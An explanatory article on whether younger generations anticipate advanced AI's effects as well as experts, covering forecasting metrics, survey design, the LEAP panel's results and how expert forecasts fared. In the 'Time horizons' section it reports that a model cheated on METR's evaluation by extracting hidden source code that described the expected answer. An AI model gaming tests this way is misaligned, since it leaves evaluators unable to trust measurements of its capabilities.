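# Do Younger Generations Foresee the Impact of Advanced AI as Well as Experts Do?

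## What it means to foresee the impact of AI

Advanced AI is a broad term for artificial intelligence that can do at least most of the intellectual work people are paid to do. Several companies are trying to build it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term that usually means a system that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, though definitions vary between surveys. Researchers, governments and investors forecast when such systems will arrive and what will follow, and pollsters ask the public similar questions.

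Gen Z, usually defined as people born from 1997 to 2012, will be about 14 to 29 years old in 2026. They will live longer than older generations with the effects of decisions about AI that mostly other people are now making. A 16-year-old in 2026 will be 40 in 2050. If young people foresee the effects of advanced AI about as well as experts do, they can use good information to choose courses and careers and to argue with their elders. Otherwise, they may live with the results of choices they never thought to contest. How well they foresee these effects is an empirical question, but it is hard to state clearly because "foreseeing the impact of AI" can mean several different things.

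At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems are large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text and other data. They increasingly work as agents that pursue a goal over many steps by operating software, writing and running code, and checking the results. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update a firm's customer records, analyse scientific data, and install and test software. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, its competing model can run loosely specified engineering work for days while delegating parts of it to hundreds of other agents. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture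 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Models of this generation still fall short in ordinary office work. Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

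### Five things that polls blur

A headline about how well young people "understand AI" may be based on any of five measurements. Awareness means having heard of AI or of some claim about it. It does not imply any particular expectation, since many people have heard that AGI is near and dismiss the idea. Use means how often someone opens a chatbot, and for what. Worry is a feeling, and a person can worry a great deal without a definite idea of what will happen or when. A timeline is an estimate of when a capability or effect will arrive, such as AI being able to complete most freelance design jobs by 2028. An expected size of effect is an estimate of how much will change, such as the number of entry-level jobs that AI will add or remove by 2035. Only timelines and expected sizes of effect count as anticipation, because only they are claims about the future that events can prove wrong.

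A hypothetical 19-year-old student has heard of AGI and can name the companies trying to build it. She uses a chatbot every day and tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI. An index built from those answers would place her near the top. The pollster then asks how likely it is that AI will be able to do most of a junior accountant's tasks by 2030. She says there is almost no chance, because her chatbot makes mistakes in her statistics homework. Asked about entry-level hiring in accountancy, she picks "about the same". Her concern is about faked videos and cheating in exams. If AI does do most of those tasks by 2030 and firms hire a third fewer juniors, she will have scored badly on both forecasts despite scoring high on awareness, use and worry. Her grandfather, who has never used a chatbot and isn't worried about AI, might have made better forecasts from reading the business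 pages.

A person can be right about what AI will be technically able to do and far wrong about how it will transform society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages: technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It traces part of the disagreement among forecasters to people answering about different stages.

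One popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is easy to misread. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses it to estimate the length of task a model should complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can automate a working day. The human times are closer to those of a newcomer or contractor than those of an employee who knows the project. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the measure has become less informative as models have improved.

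Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work suggests why AI's effects might lag behind its capabilities and then catch up quickly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models of October 2026 met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge a human employee. A manager would still have rejected the work or sent it back. But the team had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If other workplaces are similar, scores can rise for a long time with little visible effect on jobs before models begin to meet the standard on one task after another. People would then expect the effects too early if they extrapolated from the scores, or expect too little if they extrapolated from the period when jobs had barely changed.

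### Judging an expectation

An expectation is best tested against what happens, which requires the forecaster to have named an event, a date and preferably a probability. The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually clear case. On 12 August 2026 *Scientific American* published the journalist Joseph Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, which explained that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis itself. That day, anyone could have estimated the probability of a proof with AI's help by the end of the year. Alpöge released such a proof a hundred days later. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that several independent programs had checked the proof and that it established exactly the theorem already written down in Mathlib,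 Lean's shared library of mathematics. The question's wording was therefore fixed before anyone answered it. A prediction such as "AI will change everything" can never be proved wrong because it names no definite event or date.

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score. For N forecasts, with pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

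B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a person who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two components of a good score. Calibration means that, of the events to which someone gives 30%, about 30% occur. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not.

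Someone who gave the Riemann proof a 5% chance in August would score 0.90 on that question, which is terrible, but that wouldn't show they forecast badly in general. A person who gives a 5% chance to each of twenty unlikely events, and sees one of them happen, is perfectly calibrated. Forecasting skill can only be measured over many questions. This makes young people hard to judge, because a teenager asked once in a survey what year AGI will arrive gives a single answer that nobody can score yet.

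Until the outcomes are known, researchers usually compare ordinary people's answers with those of experts instead. This is a much weaker standard. If experts expect some capability in 2040, a student expects it in 2030, and it arrives in 2031, the comparison will have counted the student's answer as a ten-year error. Agreement with experts can also mislead. A student who repeats a date from an interview with a company's chief executive may match the experts without having any grounds for the date. And if half a class says 2030 and the other half says 2060, the class average of 2045 might match the experts' figure even though no student gave that answer.

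Expert opinion also changes. Sarma and colleagues report that experts now expect AGI much sooner than they did five years ago, so a young person who agreed with them then and has not changed their mind disagrees with them now. Agreement with experts is evidence of foresight if experts have a better record than other people on similar questions. But Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration, which is most of what one would need to judge how strong that evidence is.

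### Who counts as an expert

Researchers who use expert opinion as a stand-in for events have to specify whose opinion they are using. In research on AI forecasts, an expert is a person chosen for professional knowledge of AI or its effects. Some researchers may contact everyone who has published at the main machine-learning conferences, while others may invite economists or people who work at AI companies. A researcher who trains models is well placed to guess what the next model will do, but doesn't learn from that work how quickly hospitals change their software or how employers respond to a cheaper way of drafting contracts. A labour economist is likely to have the opposite strengths. Company staff have seen unreleased systems, but may also profit if the public believes in them. Sarma and colleagues want more econometricians and historians of technology in the field, and they want forecasting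 institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Skill at forecasting is different from knowledge of a subject. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on many topics, but they may know little about AI. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "superforecaster-level" performance means matching the best human forecasters, or the combined predictions of a group of them, not perfect foresight.

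The average of several forecasts can never have a larger squared error than those forecasts have on average, so a pooled panel starts with an advantage over a typical individual, whatever its members know. It is therefore unfair to compare one teenager's guess with the median forecast of a hundred specialists. A fair test would compare two pooled forecasts or two individual ones.

Even carefully chosen experts will not share a single view. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they use the same definition. A young respondent's views could therefore be close to one panel's and far from another's. The young and expert groups also overlap, since a 27-year-old machine-learning researcher belongs to both. A gap between teenagers and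 professors could reflect age, training or both, so a study needs a third group of older people with no special knowledge of AI. If 50-year-old bus drivers and shop managers differ from the experts as much as students do, the gap has little to do with being young.

### Age, period and cohort

If a survey found that people in their early twenties expect larger effects from AI than people in their sixties, it would not establish that a generation raised with AI foresees its impact better. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, distinguishes three processes that can produce a difference between age groups. An age effect comes from a person's stage of life. A period effect comes from events that affect people of all ages at once. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and the circumstances in which they formed their opinions.

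Pew uses American views on legalising marijuana to illustrate how easily the effects of age, period and generation can be confused. In 1973, when Baby Boomers were 18 to 27, 43% of them favoured legalisation. By 1990 only 17% did, which looks like people growing more cautious with age. But only 21% of Generation X, whose oldest members were then in their early to mid-twenties, favoured it. Public opinion had hardened in the 1980s among the young too, so ageing alone could not explain the fall. A single poll in 1990 would have shown the two generations almost level, but not that Boomers had been twice as likely to favour legalisation at a similar age.

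Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, because age equals the survey year minus the birth year. In a survey taken in 2026, every 20-year-old was born in about 2006, so interviewing more people cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year. If expected effects fall by a quarter of a point for each additional year of age, people may expect less as they grow older, or each later year of birth may permanently add a quarter of a point. Both explanations fit the data equally well, as does any combination of the two that adds up to the same slope.

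Repeating the survey helps but does not solve the problem, because any two of age, survey year and birth year still determine the third. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends using at least 50 years of data where possible and a statistical model, though the model's assumptions may not always hold. Using nearly 60 years of US census surveys, Pew concluded that the low marriage rate of Millennials, the generation before Gen Z, reflects their generation, but their apparent reluctance to move house does not.

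Chatbots like today's have been publicly available for about four years, and new models keep changing what people are reacting to. Researchers who find an age gap in expectations about AI therefore need theory or other data to interpret it, as *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* says of studies based on a single survey. One check is to compare younger and older people who use AI equally often and for similar purposes. If the gap closes, familiarity with AI, which a 60-year-old could also gain, is a more likely explanation than birth year.

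## What experts and the public predict

Measuring how far young people's expectations differ from those of experts requires experts to predict specific dates and numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has been asking experts for such forecasts since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters and ordinary Americans answer the same questions, so LEAP also shows what the general public expects.

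### How LEAP collects forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers on AI policy. The institute looked for people a policymaker would be likely to consult, using lists of highly cited authors, contributors to leading models and think-tank staff. The experts who answered the first wave were 37 on average, and the institute weights their answers to match a target population in which 16% are under 30.

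Each wave has five or six questions. A panellist sees some background, a recent figure where one exists, and the rule by which the institute will later decide the answer. For an event, the panellist gives a probability and the institute applies the Brier score. For a quantity, the panellist usually gives three numbers: one that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 75% chance. If q is the number given for the chance τ, and y is the outcome, the penalty is

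τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, or (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

The experts were asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and their median answers for the three numbers were 9%, 18% and 28%. If the true figure is 20%, those answers will receive penalties of 2.75, 1 and 2 points. Under this rule, as under the Brier score, people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, though Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for a few winners can tempt people to give extreme answers.

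Most members of LEAP's public group had already taken part in the institute's more demanding studies, so they are not a random sample of the country. They spend a median of 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. The institute weights their answers by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for how much they enjoy forecasting surveys. The experts are also self-selected. Of the 4,013 people on the institute's expanded lists, 280 had completed a survey. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. The results hardly changed when the institute gave that group less weight. Not everyone answers every survey; 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public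 took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

### A public that expects less

In the first three waves, the public usually expected less from AI than the experts did. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 announcement of the panel, reports that the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. In the rest, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public's median forecast was 12%. Experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the public expected 15%. Experts expected 18% of work hours to be AI-assisted in 2030, and the public expected 10%.

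These gaps look smaller when compared with the spread among the experts. A quarter of them forecast that 9% or less of work hours would be AI-assisted, and another quarter forecast 30% or more, so a forecast of 10% falls within the middle half of expert forecasts. The experts disagreed even more about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. A student could differ from the median expert by 30 points on that question and still agree with many of the experts.

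The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about the longer term. The table gives the main results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first two rows are medians, and the others are averages among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
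| Year AI will reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change over nine months | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

The first two rows use METR's time horizon, at a stricter success rate than the usual 50%. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the wave opened. All three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of the year, expecting the horizon to at least double. They disagreed about how long it would then take to go from three hours to eight, although that requires fewer than one and a half doublings.

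The public's two answers imply a doubling in about eight months, followed by a pace of more than seven years per doubling. The experts' answers imply about seven months and then nearly three years, and the superforecasters' about seven months and then fifteen years. These are medians from separate questions, so a pair may not match any one person's views. Still, every group expected progress to slow, and the public expected it to slow drastically. People may base their answer about the next eight months on recent figures and their answer about the next decade on a general sense of how fast the world changes, in which case the public's 2037 answer reflects very little about software.

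The lower rows use the Technological Richter Scale, which the American writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. It is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, and LEAP uses these levels:

- Level 5 is a successful product in its category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper.
- Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the video recorder.
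- Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media.
- Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity or the car.
- Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.
- Level 10 changes the fate of the planet, as the rise of humans did.

Panellists divide 100% among the levels, and the expected impact is the average level weighted by those probabilities. An expected impact of 8 could come from someone certain of Level 8 or from someone who gives even odds to Levels 6 and 10. In spring 2026 the experts on average gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought Level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, with their most common choice rising from Level 7 in 2025 to Level 8 nine months later.

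The public's answers hardly changed, so the gap between them and the experts' answers grew from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level. Each step from year to decade to century multiplies the length of time by ten. If impact rises at the same rate, a gap of 0.81 of a level is a more than sixfold difference in expected impact. The institute has said that it will not resolve the question, which it considers inherently subjective, so the answers are closer to considered opinions than to forecasts that events can prove wrong.

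### The date for AGI

In the same wave, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% probability that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These answers do not show that experts expect AGI by 2050. The 50% figure is about when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, not when AGI will arrive, and it assumes that they will agree before 2100.

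The dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement this century. Accounting for it gives about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement this century, with a median year of 2047. The institute's post on the wave gives no AGI date for the public.

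The other problem is that the post defines AGI in two ways, so it is unclear what the panel would be agreeing about. The main text defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote defines AGI as a commercial system that exceeds the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

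The footnote requires more skill, since the best person in a field is well above the 90th percentile, but it sets no limit on cost and does not require competence in every occupation. A system that beats the best humans at 95% of office tasks but fails at most of what judges do would meet only the footnote's definition. An affordable system that is better than nine in ten professionals at everything, but never the best, would meet only the main text's definition. Students' predictions of when AGI will arrive can be compared with 2050 only if the students were given the longer definition.

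### The trouble with the three scenarios

The institute first misdescribed the question behind one of LEAP's most eye-catching early results. In the first wave, panellists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator that can take on almost any freelance software job of up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it can compete with or surpass the best human minds, write prizewinning novels and compress years of research into months or less. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

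The panellists were actually asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a share of votes is not a probability. One pointed out that forecasting 55% of the vote for Joe Biden does not mean giving him a 55% chance of winning.

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share choosing "rapid" would then be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate would give the same answer if he believed that 26% of the panel were enthusiasts who would choose "rapid" regardless.

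The institute accepted the objection and changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP's panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new description is accurate, but how respondents understood the question is still unknown. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and members of the public may have done so more often because they have less practice at such questions.

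Critics also complained that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes AI that can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Someone who expected much less still had to choose one of the three scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute correctly replied that "best match" also covers slower progress, but a list that starts so high may still suggest to an undecided person that a great deal is bound to happen. The institute has kept using scenarios. In its report on LEAP's ninth wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimate a risk on the assumption that AI progresses as a given scenario describes.

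### Growth, jobs and whether AI will do good

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios but asked people directly how likely each one was. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 members of the public.

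In this study, the public's main forecasts were much like those of the other groups. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, above the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Each group also expected a small fall in the share of adults who have or want a job, about as large as the ageing of the population alone would cause.

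The agreement between economists and the public may reflect a shared habit of extrapolating from the past more than a shared theory. Economists who expected growth to stay near its past rate cited historical averages, slow adoption and infrastructure bottlenecks. A member of the public could reach the same number by assuming that next year's economy will resemble last year's. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If rapid progress happens, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year and a fall in labour-force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050.

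The groups did disagree about policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public favoured both retraining and the broader measures.

Pew Research Center found a much wider gap when it asked about attitudes. In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts, whom it chose from authors and speakers at AI conferences. The results, published in April 2025, showed that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 39% of the experts expected it to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public.

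The public expects AI to be less capable and less widely used than experts do in LEAP, yet is more likely than experts to tell Pew that AI will reduce the number of jobs. These results can both be true because Pew asked about the direction of the effect, not its size. A person who thinks AI will remove 1% of jobs and a person who thinks it will remove 40% would both answer "fewer". Even experts could read "fewer" in two ways. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, against 6.8% if the existing trend continued. That means more jobs than today but fewer than the trend would produce, so someone with that forecast could reasonably give Pew either answer. As Murphy and colleagues note, Pew's questions about the next 20 years do not specify measurable outcomes, so they cannot show which group has better foresight.

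LEAP's eighth wave included a similar question about AI's overall effect on the country over 20 years. In that survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a positive effect. The share of experts who expected one was almost the same in both studies, but the share of the public was 25 points higher in LEAP than in Pew. The surveys were about 20 months apart and may have offered different answer options. Still, the simplest explanation is that people who volunteer for repeated surveys about technology like technology more than most people do. That makes LEAP's public a poor substitute for a random sample, and perhaps an even poorer one for a classroom.

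### When the public was ahead of the experts

Older surveys found the opposite gap, with non-experts expecting advanced AI sooner than researchers did. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked both groups when computers would have an even chance of being able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among AI researchers and 2039 among non-experts. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. Machine-learning researchers who answered a comparable question in 2016 had expected an even chance by around 2061.

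Differences in definition could explain much of Zhang and Dafoe's result. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had to imagine machines that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than outperforming the median person at almost all tasks. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance by 2047 when asked about all tasks, but by 2116 when asked about fully automating all occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the change in wording moved the date by 69 years, about three times Walsh's gap between researchers and non-experts. Walsh, however, gave both groups the same definition, so wording alone doesn't explain his result.

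Requiring people to name a year may also distort the results. Someone who sees a 50% chance that human-level AI will ever exist, and would expect it in 2039 if it does, will look like an early believer if asked only for the year. LEAP's AGI question avoids this by first asking whether it will happen. If such doubters are more common among the public than among researchers, surveys that require a year will make the public look too early. This might have affected the answers to Walsh's survey, but not to Zhang and Dafoe's, which asked for the probability at fixed dates, so anyone who thought the idea absurd could have answered close to zero. However, some of their respondents may have given a figure near 50% to mean that they had no idea.

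The samples differed too. Murphy and colleagues describe Walsh's non-experts as people with a demonstrated interest in AI, who may well expect more of it than their neighbours do. Zhang and Dafoe used a general online polling panel, so enthusiasm is a weaker explanation for their results. LEAP's public consists of practised survey-takers who see past figures, write out their reasons and can win money for accuracy, all of which may encourage caution. Murphy and colleagues checked whether the more accurate members of the public expected more or less progress than the others and found only weak correlations in different directions, which counts against forecasting skill as the cause of the difference between surveys. But they were comparing practised forecasters with each other, and most people in the older surveys had no such practice.

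Experts gave machines an even chance of being able to do all tasks by about 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. This narrows the gap between experts and non-experts but doesn't reverse it, because 2047 and the 2050 in LEAP's AGI question are both later than the 2039 given by Walsh's non-experts in 2017. If today's public still held that view, it would expect such machines sooner than experts do.

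Differences in questions and samples probably explain most of the apparent reversal, with a shift in expert opinion adding to it. The older surveys were about human-level machines, which people know from films as well as from the news. LEAP's figures for the public mostly concern narrower things, such as working hours, drug sales and software tasks. A person can expect human-level machines by 2040 and also expect driverless cars to provide only an eighth of ride-hailing trips in 2030. A direct test would be to ask both groups in the same wave when they expect AGI, using one definition, and publish both sets of dates.

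None of these headline comparisons breaks down the public's forecasts by age. LEAP compares experts, superforecasters and the public, as well as experts in different fields, while Karger and colleagues compare five groups defined by profession or forecasting record. Pew reports some attitudes by age, but those are not dated forecasts. The institute already uses its panellists' ages to weight the answers. If its public sample resembles the adult population, about 280 of the 1,400 are under 30, enough to show whether young adults' forecast for eight-hour software tasks is closer to the experts' 2030 or the public's 2037.

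## How accurate the experts have been

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

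| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
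| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, surprised them most. The four errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a forecaster who missed that was bound to be wrong on all four. Had the results been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

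Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in accuracy, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. These figures cover every subject, so they don't show how far behind the public was on AI.

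Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules suited the tournament because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A teenager who predicted no change on every question would have done respectably overall but been wrong about all four AI results. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the current trend.

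The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about the risks of catastrophe by 2100, and found almost no correlation. A good record over three years is therefore little help in choosing between two experts who disagree about those risks.

LEAP's experts made a similar mistake, though they had seen three more years of progress. Late in 2025 the institute asked them how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. According to a comment beneath the post, the test had only 15 hard problems, of which earlier models had between them solved three and GPT-5.2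 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 reached their 2030 forecast within weeks by solving about three more problems than they had expected for 2026.

### The Millennium problems and the Brier score

LEAP's experts did better on famous mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, as Williams recounts. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It also meets LEAP's criterion, because Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent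 checks* (2026). The median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 30%, which scores 0.49, to 81%, which scores 0.04.

Over a few months, forecasters did much worse. Even after Navier-Stokes, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Suppose another forecaster had answered the superforecasters' question with 40%. Since the event happened, the two scores are

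10% forecast: (0.10 − 1)² = (−0.90)² = 0.81

40% forecast: (0.40 − 1)² = (−0.60)² = 0.36

The 40% forecast scores much better, although it was also below 50%. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports an average penalty of 0.081 for superforecasters on questions about many subjects, so one surprise of this kind gives them ten times their usual penalty.

If no further problem had been solved, the squared error would have been 0.01 for the 10% forecast and 0.16 for the 40% forecast. Over ten similar questions, if one event happens, a person who always says 10% averages 0.09 and a person who always says 40% averages 0.18. If four happen, the averages are 0.33 and 0.24. The person who says 40% has the lower average error only when such events happen more than a quarter of the time, and one proof isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

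The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the tournament results. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' predictions of the four AI results average about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would have earned 0.25. But all four events happened, and scoring forecasters only on AI's successes favors those most excited about AI. Someone who said 100% each time would have scored a perfect zero.

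An expert's forecast of "60% by 2040" is consistent with the event happening in 2026, but the early date is still evidence for a faster view of progress. An expert who thought a solution equally likely in each year until one came would have given 2026 about a 6% chance. Another expert might also have said 60% by 2040 but put half of that on 2026, giving it a 30% chance. Because the second probability is five times the first, anyone who had found the two views equally plausible should now favour the faster one by five to one. The date is much weaker evidence about whether 60% was a sensible total.

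The forecasters may also have been surprised partly because the problem was closer to a solution than they knew. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, the forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics as well as in AI.

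### Time horizons

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon began to look too low before the survey closed. All three groups' medians for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours at 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the deadline, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

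Measuring later models has been difficult. When METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted the runs where it detected cheating.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. The update uses a new set of longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

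Faisal does not give a success rate for the working week, so the figure can't be compared directly with LEAP's question, which asks about an 80% success rate. If the week is a 50% horizon, it can be roughly converted using GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, which was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The same ratio would turn a 40-hour week into about 7 hours. A second estimate, which starts from May's 3 hours 6 minutes and doubles every 3.6 months, gives between 10 and 11 hours by late November. Both estimates are at least double what any of LEAP's groups expected for the end of the year. The first is below the eight hours that the median expert expected only in 2030, and the second is above it.

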